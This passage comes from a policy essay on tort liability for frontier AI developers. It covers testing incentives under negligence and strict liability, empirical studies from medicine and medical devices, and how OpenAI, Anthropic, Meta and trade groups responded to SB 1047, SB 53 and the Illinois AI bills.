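- If it doesn't test, it expects to pay $3 million.
- If it tests and repairs the flaw under strict liability, it bears the full $4 million, because its records help the victims of any remaining harm.
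- If it tests and repairs the flaw under negligence, its costs are $2 million if juries always accept that it took reasonable care, and $4 million if they never do.
- If it tests and ignores the result, its costs are $11 million, before any punitive damages.

Under strict liability, the developer does best by not testing, but under negligence it tests as long as it expects juries to accept its defence more than half the time.

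Ramakrishnan argues that the same problem arises under strict liability, even though the victim no longer has to prove carelessness. Juries would still use evidence of carelessness to award punitive damages or more money for pain and suffering. Evidence that the product caused the harm would also hurt the company more, since it could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the model on the developer's own servers for a cyberattack, the logs may prove it, but if the criminal runs a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to show which model was used. The developer therefore has a reason to allow downloads, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, a jury could at least count that choice against the developer.

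The problem in the worked example arises because victims need the developer's records to prove their case. If they could always prove it without them, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for not testing, and it would test under either rule. Evidence from former employees or independent testers therefore makes it less profitable not to test.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also make a developer that wrongfully injured someone pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent evaluators. In the example, increasing the award by more than a third would make testing cheaper than not testing, even under strict liability. After a catastrophe, directors of a company that had hired no independent investigators could be personally liable.

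He doubts that such measures would be enough, and wants government officials or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he called tort law the best way to regulate AI and said that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

### What lawsuits bring to light

A developer that is sued may also have to hand over private test results, internal messages and minutes of meetings about a release during discovery. Courts can punish a company for destroying documents when it expects a lawsuit, so a company that wants to avoid having damaging records is safer not creating them in the first place.

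Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, who found that private lawyers' investigations had helped start car recalls. He also cites research suggesting that companies are deterred more by the damage a lawsuit does to their reputation than by its financial cost. Negligence claims tend to reveal more than strict liability claims, because the plaintiff has to show what the company did wrong.

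The malfunction rule Ramakrishnan proposes would let some plaintiffs skip that step. He accepts that less information would probably come out, partly because he thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He also expects many plaintiffs to investigate anyway in the hope of larger awards.

The suits against OpenAI give him some support. The Raines allege that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. Suzanne Adams's estate alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. But plaintiffs file complaints before discovery, so these allegations must have come from other sources, and no jury has decided whether they are true.

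Much of what lawyers learn in discovery never reaches the public. Judges often allow companies to keep documents confidential, and a settlement can prevent a public trial, as it did in *Garcia*.

European plaintiffs generally have weaker rights to see the other side's documents. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed EU directive on AI liability that would have let courts order providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a provider refused, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025. Such a presumption would discourage companies from hiding test results, but would do less to discourage them from skipping tests.

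### Standards that outsiders write

Written standards could help with those missing tests. Courts can require more care than an industry usually takes, as one did in the case of the tugs without radios. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards therefore already carry legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. government agency. A companion document on generative AI suggests that companies plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without such a plan appears to be breaching its duty of care.

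That conclusion is too strong, because NIST lets companies apply the framework as best suits their needs, and a plaintiff would still have to prove that the missing plan caused the injury. But a jury could reasonably give the framework some weight.

A standard that named a particular test would also make it easier to prove that a developer who skipped the test was careless. In the worked example, if victims could win more than 40% of the time without the developer's records, testing would be the cheaper choice under negligence, even for a developer that expected juries to reject its defence.

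Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough documentation protects responsible companies. They cite research on nuclear security by Decker and Rauhut, in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. Ramakrishnan fears that the same records will help plaintiffs. Both can be right, because a memo about a danger helps the company if the company fixed the danger, but helps plaintiffs if the company ignored it.

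### Evidence from medicine

Some of the best evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from hospitals. Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what malpractice victims could recover for non-economic losses such as pain and suffering. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) found that such caps were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals.

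*The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) describes a working-paper version of the study. Zabinski and Black used hospital discharge records from 31 states between 1999 and 2010, and compared changes in the five states that adopted caps with changes in the other 26. They combined 22 indicators of patient safety because each kind of injury was too rare to be informative alone. After the caps, malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31% and the injuries rose by 16%.

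An effect of this size is surprising. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an earlier draft for the legal scholarship website Jotwell, pointed out that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, that most states require doctors to carry insurance, and that a doctor's premium seldom depends on their own record. The draft found no clear rise in deaths. It did find that safety worsened gradually, which may explain why studies of the first years after a cap had missed the change. Zabinski and Black acknowledged that something else might have changed in the five states.

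Other evidence is less clear. In 2020 Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies and concluded that most showed no significant link between a higher risk of malpractice liability and better care. Needleman replies that many of the samples were too small to reveal an effect on rare events, and that nearly all the estimates pointed towards worse care when reforms reduced liability. He was arguing for a higher cap in California, but his statistical point is fair, because a small study can miss a real effect.

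The results for car accidents are also mixed. Some researchers found a marked rise in road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec replaced car accident lawsuits with no-fault compensation. Others found that no-fault laws in American states had no effect.

Doctors who fear lawsuits may also provide extra care that does little good. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied the U.S. military health system, where active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals but family members treated there can. When the military closed some of its hospitals, many active-duty patients moved to civilian hospitals, where they could sue.

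NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study by Frakes and Gruber that covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. When hospital inpatients could not sue, spending on them was about 5% lower and they had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to these patients, though they call their evidence on spending "suggestive". The findings may not apply as well outside the military, because military doctors are more likely than others to receive a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than the general population.

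The figure for diagnostic testing seems to contradict Ramakrishnan, because doctors tested more when they could be sued. But a doctor usually tests for an illness that medical care did not cause, and another doctor can see from the patient's records which tests are missing. A developer tests for faults in its own product, and outsiders may not know what else it could have tested for. Fear of lawsuits might therefore lead developers to run the tests that everyone expects and avoid unusual ones.

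### Evidence on invention

Companies often claim that liability discourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms that spent more on liability insurance also tended to spend more on research and development, relative to their size. Viscusi and Moore estimated that liability raised research intensity by 15% at the average level of liability costs, but lowered it at very high levels.

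One explanation is that liability makes safer designs more valuable. But the comparison does not establish causation, because inventive firms may sell riskier products.

An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, described in their 2019 paper *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, also linked liability to more invention. When states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, firms applied for fewer patents on medical devices. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits may have had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

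Their study of medical implants found the opposite effect. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont instead, because it had supplied the polymer and had plenty of money. Around the same time, a leading maker of silicone breast implants also went bankrupt, and patients sued the silicone suppliers. Suppliers of both materials began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including from implants other than those for jaws and breasts.

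Galasso and Luo examined US medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because those implants' own failures might have discouraged inventors. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad. Polymer suppliers did not file significantly fewer polymer patents. Implants were a small part of their business, so they could leave that market and keep inventing for other customers.

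In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped design or make the implant. Patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, though they did not subtract the value of any injuries that patients avoided.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, a period with 37 mass litigations that included more than 215,000 individual cases. While a litigation lasted, typically about seven years, the companies being sued introduced new products in the affected category about 40% less often. The rate recovered soon afterwards, and the companies' patenting and other product lines did not slow down. Products introduced after the litigation had fewer and less severe reported problems than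 earlier ones.

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes most reports of problems with medical devices, but for two decades it kept some in a separate, hidden database. In the same study, Galasso and Luo found that whether the reports were public significantly affected the likelihood of a lawsuit. If publication makes lawsuits more likely, as seems natural, companies that can choose what to disclose have a reason to withhold information.

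### When markets and regulators already protect people

Liability could change behaviour and still not be worth its cost. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that this is often true for widely sold products. Customers avoid companies with a reputation for hurting people, and regulators set safety standards, so lawsuits may do little more to improve safety. Victims often have insurance that covers some of their losses. For each dollar victims receive through the liability system, legal expenses average more than a dollar.

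The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that these studies of a few products fell far short of proving that lawsuits generally add nothing to safety. They also think the comparison of costs and benefits leaves out what they see as the main purpose of tort law, which is to let injured people hold the wrongdoer to account.

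For frontier AI, the answer depends on who gets hurt. Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies best to a popular chatbot, whose users can switch to a rival if they think it is dangerous. The argument is still weaker for chatbots than for cars, because chatbot users know less about the risks than car buyers do and regulators do less. It hardly applies to harm to strangers, such as the food wholesaler.

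### From hospitals and implants to frontier AI

All these studies are about other industries. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the analysis of access fees described earlier, does cover AI companies, but it is a theoretical model and does not measure how they have responded to liability.

The implant study may be the most applicable to frontier AI. Like DuPont, frontier developers supply a general-purpose input to many industries, and some of their customers are start-ups that could not pay a large award. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. A developer might refuse to supply companies that build AI therapists or medical advisers, particularly after Google failed to get the claims against it in *Garcia* dismissed. The public would lose some useful products, but the refusal might also prevent some deaths.

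The study gives less reason to expect that liability would stop frontier research, since DuPont lost little by giving up implants and kept inventing polymers. But a developer sued over its general-purpose model could not leave that market so easily. The device companies cut back in one product category and carried on in the rest, whereas a fault in a frontier model might affect nearly everything its developer sells. A 40% slowdown lasting seven years would matter far more if it extended to all those products.

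The device industry's safety gains may also be hard to reproduce. Device makers had to satisfy the FDA whether or not anyone sued them, so they had less freedom to avoid inconvenient tests.

The hospital studies are most relevant to fairly common, modest harms, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot. Developers might respond more strongly than doctors, because insurers pay most malpractice claims, while a large developer could have to pay much of an award itself. But a 16% change in routine hospital injuries is weak evidence of how liability would affect the risk of a disaster that has never happened and would cost more than the company is worth.

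Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. A strictly liable developer gains nothing from making a disaster smaller if even the smaller one would bankrupt it. Under negligence, releasing the model in a safer way might persuade a jury that the company had been careful, and so save it from bankruptcy. The company's lawyers could make this argument to executives deciding how much to spend on precautions.

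Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident. Suppose a developer has caused more harm than it can pay for, but the trial is two years away. It has little to lose from a second accident, and its best hope of survival may be to rush out a more powerful model and earn enough to pay the first victims. Ramakrishnan expects any form of liability to create some of this temptation, but he thinks a negligence rule would reduce it, since the developer might win the first case and would not want the jury to hear about new risks it was taking.

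## What developers have supported and opposed

The claim that frontier developers oppose tort liability more than any other measure is hard to test, because legislators usually combine several measures in one bill, and a company that opposes the bill may not say which part it objects to most. The best test would be to compare the same company's responses to separate disclosure, audit, approval and liability rules.

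### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent catastrophes from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and be able to shut a model down. It also required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

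The bill also required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million, which is small compared with $500 million of damage. The duty of care might have mattered more, because victims could have cited it in their own negligence suits.

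Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether people used them in risky settings.

### Criminal penalties for false statements

An earlier version of SB 1047 would also have made developers criminally liable, though for lying rather than for causing harm. They would have had to certify a model's dangers to the state under penalty of perjury.

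The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which has invested in nearly 100 AI companies, strongly objected to making executives list risks in certificates under penalty of perjury. It accepted that perjury requires a wilful falsehood, but argued that executives would have to guess which risks to list and might be prosecuted for leaving out a terrible but unlikely one. It said their lawyers would therefore tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less informative.

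Wiener called the claim that developers could go to jail "categorically false", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The claim was partly true, since prosecutors could have charged an executive with perjury for knowingly lying in a certificate, but not for an honest mistake about a model's risks.

Anthropic, which was friendlier to SB 1047, also asked the legislature to remove the references to perjury and criminal penalties. By late August the legislature had replaced the bill's criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one (Fortune, 2024). It thus dropped criminal liability but kept the duty of care. Anthropic's request shows that even a fairly sympathetic developer disliked criminal penalties, but it is weak evidence of how developers would react to a crime of causing a disaster, which the bill did not propose.

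### Liability for other people's misuse

The amendments did not satisfy the trade groups. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill on behalf of a coalition that included TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The Chamber treated perjury as an issue "at the edges of the bill". Its list of unresolved problems began with the "untenable liability" it said developers would face.

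The Chamber compared a model to a car engine whose designer had to guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car with it, and was automatically liable if someone did. In the same way, if a stranger trained a published model further on data about biological weapons, the original developer would be liable for the result.

This exaggerates what the bill required. It required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety, and prohibited only unreasonable risks. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Anyone who trained an existing model further, spending more than $10 million and using enough computing power, counted as the developer of a new model and had their own duties.

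The Chamber made a stronger point when it asked what reasonable care would mean for a model that other people can change. The bill required the original developer to consider the risks of some modified copies, but the developer of a published model cannot monitor the people who change it or cut off their access.

Meta, which was publishing its most capable models at the time, made this complaint. According to the newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), the Meta executive Rob Sherman wrote that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, and so discourage them from keeping their technology open. He also objected to the testing rules, and the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him as saying that they required developers "to meet standards that don't exist".

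The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023, similarly argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that liability for "all kinds of downstream uses" would make it unviable to publish models. It asked legislators only to limit developers' obligations to situations the developers control.

OpenAI (2024) also opposed SB 1047, but its letter never mentions liability. It argued that the federal government has the expertise to deal with biological and nuclear risks, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that companies might leave California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly true, though OpenAI did object to having the state's attorney general and a new state board enforce the bill, but only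 because it wanted federal agencies to do the work.

OpenAI added that it shared the concerns of Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, complained that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable for later misuse, but OpenAI quoted only her warnings about innovation and companies leaving. It would therefore be a stretch to treat OpenAI's reference to her concerns as an objection to liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts.

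### Anthropic's case for liability after a disaster

Anthropic (2024) took almost the opposite position to the California Chamber's. In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, it offered to support SB 1047 if legislators used deterrence in place of most "pre-harm enforcement," its term for fines and orders against a company whose model had not yet hurt anyone.

Under its proposal, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the protocol fell short of best practice in a way that contributed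 to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had also helped cause it.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that AI safety was too new for a state agency to know which precautions work, so fixed rules might be useless or burdensome. The second was that developers know their systems better than legislators do, so it is better to hold developers responsible for results. Weil makes much the same argument for strict liability.

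Anthropic also had an answer to the Chamber's engine example. It argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer isn't responsible because it had no realistic way to prevent this, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The argument is persuasive for a model on the developer's own servers but weaker for one with published weights, since users may be able to train the refusals out of it.

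The letter recommended deterrence partly because it should appeal to people who doubt that catastrophes are likely, since they could skip precautions "at their own peril". But if they were wrong, other people would suffer before they did.

Weil broadly agreed with Anthropic's preference for deterrence but called the liability it had endorsed "deeply inadequate". Under that standard, a developer that followed best practice would owe nothing even if its model helped someone shut down a city's power grid. Anthropic's letter says that best practice in AI safety is still a subject of research, so following it might not protect anyone. Weil thought Anthropic should also accept his proposal for punitive damages after near misses, because no company could pay for the largest catastrophes.

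The legislature adopted many but not all of Anthropic's amendments. In August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. Anthropic (2024) listed the effect on tort law among the benefits, because the bill would make clear that developers could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse and would connect their liability to the quality of their protocols.

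Anthropic's worries were about other parts of the bill, which let the attorney general seek an injunction before any harm had occurred and let a state agency issue binding requirements for auditors. Anthropic was concerned that auditors would have to judge something as vague as "reasonable care". It also thought the deadlines for reporting incidents were too short and the protections for whistleblowers too broad.

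So at least one frontier developer ranked the measures in the opposite order from what the claim predicts. Anthropic's proposal would have been fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because it already had a safety protocol and would have faced few penalties unless a catastrophe occurred. But a company whose main goal was to avoid tort liability would not have asked a legislature to clarify that it can be liable for what its users do.

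### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and relies mainly on disclosure. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties from those that don't comply. The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe.

Anthropic endorsed the bill and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said it would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

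SB 53 passed without the duty of care in the 2024 bill, but it differed in other ways too, so its passage doesn't show that liability was the obstacle in 2024. Late amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million. Developers that disliked audits or shutdown rules had as much reason to prefer SB 53 as those that disliked lawsuits.

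### Illinois: a liability shield and an audit law

Illinois provides a better test, because in 2026 its legislature considered liability and audits in separate bills.

OpenAI backed Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer also had to follow the protocol before releasing the model, and the report had to summarise the results of its tests. The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets.

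A critical harm was the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. It also had to come about in one of two ways:

- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- through conduct by the model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

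The developer did not need to publish the documents if it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that had written a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

Under SB 3444's shield, a developer whose carelessness led to $900 million of property damage could have owed the full amount, but it would have owed nothing if the damage had reached $1 billion. Weil wants a developer's liability to rise with the size of the danger, while the bill would have removed liability where the danger was greatest.

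Suppose the agent service that could do $2 billion of damage malfunctioned by breaking into computers. Its developer would expect to pay no damages, whether or not it had spent $10 million on monitoring, unless it was found reckless. A developer that had not looked very hard for the danger would be hard to call reckless. The required protocol would give the developer some reason to look, but the developer would write the protocol itself.

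Anthropic's proposal for SB 1047 also relied on published protocols, but it would have let a weak protocol count against a developer after a disaster. Under SB 3444, a weak protocol would protect a developer as well as a strong one, as long as it covered the required topics and the developer followed it.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes a statement to Wired in which OpenAI said that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still allowing people and businesses to use the technology. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind does not usually matter in law when the company does something highly dangerous, and that intention would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Weil, also a law professor, told Munis that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible".

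Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported SB 3261, which would have required developers and large chatbot providers to publish a plan for public safety and child protection (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). Munis reports that the bill would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic therefore supported liability for harm that chatbots are already alleged to have caused, not only for hypothetical catastrophes.

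SB 3444 never left the Illinois Senate. On 22 May 2026 it went back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

The legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires large developers to report safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and sets civil penalties for violations, according to Emanuel Chris Welch's *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*. It was also the first American law to require annual third-party audits. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill while the legislature was considering it.

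For OpenAI, this is the clearest evidence for the claim. In the same state and the same year, it supported a law that makes it submit to outside auditors and a bill, SB 3444, that would have freed it from liability for the worst harms. But the bill would not have affected most of the lawsuits OpenAI faces. The families of people who died after conversations with ChatGPT could still have sued, because none of those cases involves close to 100 victims, and so could the food wholesaler that lost $400,000. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that it wanted protection against ruinous claims, but does not show that it wanted to abolish tort law for AI.

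### SB 813 and the European directive

The first draft of another California bill, SB 813, offered developers a safe harbour in 2025 on more demanding terms. The attorney general would have authorised private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The defence would have covered ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. California enacted a later version of the bill in September 2026.

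The draft is weak evidence about what developers want, because its sponsor was Fathom, a non-profit. But it shows why support for audits can be hard to interpret. A developer might welcome an auditor for safety reasons, or because a certificate would protect it in court.

In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, its 2022 proposal to help injured people obtain evidence, because it did not expect agreement on it. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, blamed industry lobbying.

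Even if Voss was right, the EU did not abandon liability. In 2024 it adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain injuries and losses from defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Industry opponents of the AI Liability Directive could reasonably have argued that one new set of liability rules was enough.

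### What developers put in their contracts

Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 cap its total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240. The terms also require business users to indemnify OpenAI, or cover its costs, if someone else sues over their use of the service.

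Anthropic's consumer terms have contained a similar cap. So a company can support liability in a letter to a legislature while limiting its own liability in its contracts. Doing both isn't necessarily hypocritical, since most software companies use such terms, and a company that was alone in dropping them would take on costs its rivals avoid. But it is a reason not to treat public letters as a company's whole position.

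Andreessen Horowitz argued that SB 1047 would create new liability because contracts between developers and users often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss. This is true of the contracts, but it has little bearing on the harms the bill addressed. The victims of a biological weapon would have suffered more than financial loss, and most would have had no contract with the developer.

The food wholesaler isn't bound by OpenAI's terms either. If a retailer used an OpenAI agent and the agent corrupted the wholesaler's software, the wholesaler could still sue OpenAI for its full loss. OpenAI could then ask the retailer to reimburse it under the indemnity. The indemnity only helps OpenAI if the customer can pay, so it would be worth little after a very large accident. California courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that excuse fraud or gross negligence.

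Developers sometimes accept more liability than the law requires. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over its models' output. It did so to attract customers who feared being sued, but people who don't do business with a developer can't bargain for protection in the same way.

### National rules, approval and political spending

OpenAI has continued to favor federal rules since SB 1047. In September 2026, it called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A national law could impose more duties on developers than they have now, but it could also preempt (displace) stricter state laws, and a company might support it for either reason.

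The trade groups have put more emphasis on preemption. CCIA wants a single national standard and has opposed individual state bills, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes. In May 2026 it asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

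Developers may dislike pre-release approval more than any other measure, although legislators have seldom proposed it. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended to a Senate subcommittee that the government create an agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. His change of mind makes it hard to argue that OpenAI has always preferred regulation to liability.

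Political donations do not suggest that tort liability is the main target either. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It soon began campaigning against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. That law makes large developers publish safety protocols and report incidents, but it gives injured people no new right to sue. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

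### The positions side by side

Google and xAI have said less publicly about these bills. A legislative analysis quoted by Transformer lists Google as opposing SB 1047 unless amended, but does not rank its objections. In comments on the White House's AI Action Plan in March 2025, Google argued that the companies that deploy a model are often better placed than its developer to manage the risks of its use. It also opposed overly broad disclosure rules. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

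In the table, "silent" means that the statements described above take no position on the measure.

| | Disclosure | Audits | Pre-release approval | Civil liability | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported it in SB 3444 and SB 315 | Supported them in SB 315 | Proposed licensing in 2023; opposed approval in 2025 | Supported a shield for catastrophes in SB 3444 | Silent |
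| Anthropic | Supported it in SB 53 and other bills | Had concerns in 2024; supported them in SB 315 | Silent on approval; opposed most enforcement before harm in 2024 | Supported it for catastrophes and for harm to children; opposed SB 3444 | Asked for its removal from SB 1047 |
| Google | Opposed overly broad rules | Silent | Silent | Emphasised the responsibility of deployers | Silent |
| Meta | Silent | Silent on audits; objected to testing duties | Silent | Objected to liability for misuse it could not prevent | Silent |
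| xAI | Sued over a training-data law | Silent | Silent | Silent; Musk supported SB 1047 as a whole | Silent |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Objected to certifying risks to the state | Objected that no standard measures existed | Silent on approval; opposed regulation at the development stage | Opposed any expansion | Opposed perjury penalties |
| Trade groups | Silent on SB 1047's disclosure rules | Silent | Silent | Called SB 1047's liability risks untenable | Treated perjury as a side issue |

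### How far the claim holds

The claim that developers resist tort liability fits the trade groups best. The California Chamber's coalition listed liability first among its specific objections to SB 1047, and kept opposing the bill after the criminal penalty was removed. But it also objected to shutdown rules and identity checks on cloud customers, and CCIA has since opposed state AI laws in general.

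Meta's objection to liability was consistent with its business. A company that publishes its models gives up control over them, so liability for misuse threatens it more than a reporting rule does. That is a reason to oppose tort liability for what strangers do with a model, but it would not explain opposition to liability for a developer's own careless testing.

The claim is partly right for OpenAI, which accepted disclosure and audits in Illinois while asking for relief from liability for catastrophes. But its chief executive has condemned pre-release approval in stronger terms than the company has used about tort law, and its letter on SB 1047 did not mention liability.

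Anthropic is a clear counterexample. It asked for liability after a disaster rather than enforcement before one, and later opposed OpenAI's liability shield. But the liability it endorsed for catastrophes was based on negligence, and it has not yet had to choose between an audit law and the strict liability that Weil proposes. Andreessen Horowitz opposed nearly everything in SB 1047, including the audits and the criminal penalties, so its letter doesn't show which provision it opposed most. There is too little evidence on Google and xAI to rank their preferences.

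The record also doesn't show that developers object to tort liability more than criminal liability, because legislators hardly ever asked them about the latter. The one criminal provision in these bills punished false statements, and both Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz wanted it removed. If a legislature proposed prison for executives whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, most of those listed as "silent" in the last column would probably soon take a position.

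## Why liability could draw more resistance than other rules

Trade groups, Meta and to some extent OpenAI have objected more to tort liability than to disclosure or audits. Companies seldom explain their motives in full, so the best way to test an explanation is to check whether companies behave as they would if it were true. Anthropic is a useful comparison because it faces most of the same pressures and has supported some forms of liability.

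### Costs without a ceiling

A developer can get a quote for an audit and budget for it, but it can't do that with damages. Suppose audits cost $20 million a year, while liability brings a 1% chance each year of paying $2 billion. The average annual cost is the same. Shareholders who own a little of many companies might not mind which they face, but founders whose wealth is all in one company would probably prefer the audits.

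Developers with this worry would accept penalties they could calculate, and would ask for relief from the largest claims first. Anthropic (2026) did the first when its *Advanced AI Framework* proposed fines that grow with a company's global revenue. OpenAI did the second when it backed a liability shield in Illinois that covered only catastrophes.

Some proposals would expose companies to very large claims even without a catastrophe. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a pending bill that would let users sue for at least $5,000 for each harmful violation of the bill's privacy and operating rules. A faulty update that broke these rules and harmed a million users could lead to claims of $5 billion.

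But regulation can also bring unexpected costs. In June 2026 the U.S. government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. At Anthropic's revenue rate at the end of July, three weeks of sales were worth about $3.75 billion, though the company would have lost less if customers kept paying for its other models.

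Companies also resist other kinds of expensive rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws, found that modest state rules resembling existing industry practice had passed, while the most demanding proposals had failed. This pattern is as consistent with a general dislike of cost as with a particular dislike of lawsuits.

### Nobody to bargain with

Before a regulator writes a rule, a company can meet with it, suggest wording and ask for exceptions. Under liability, the company can settle with someone it has already injured, but it can't agree in advance with future victims on what it will owe them, or negotiate with the juries that may hear their cases, since each jury serves for only one case.

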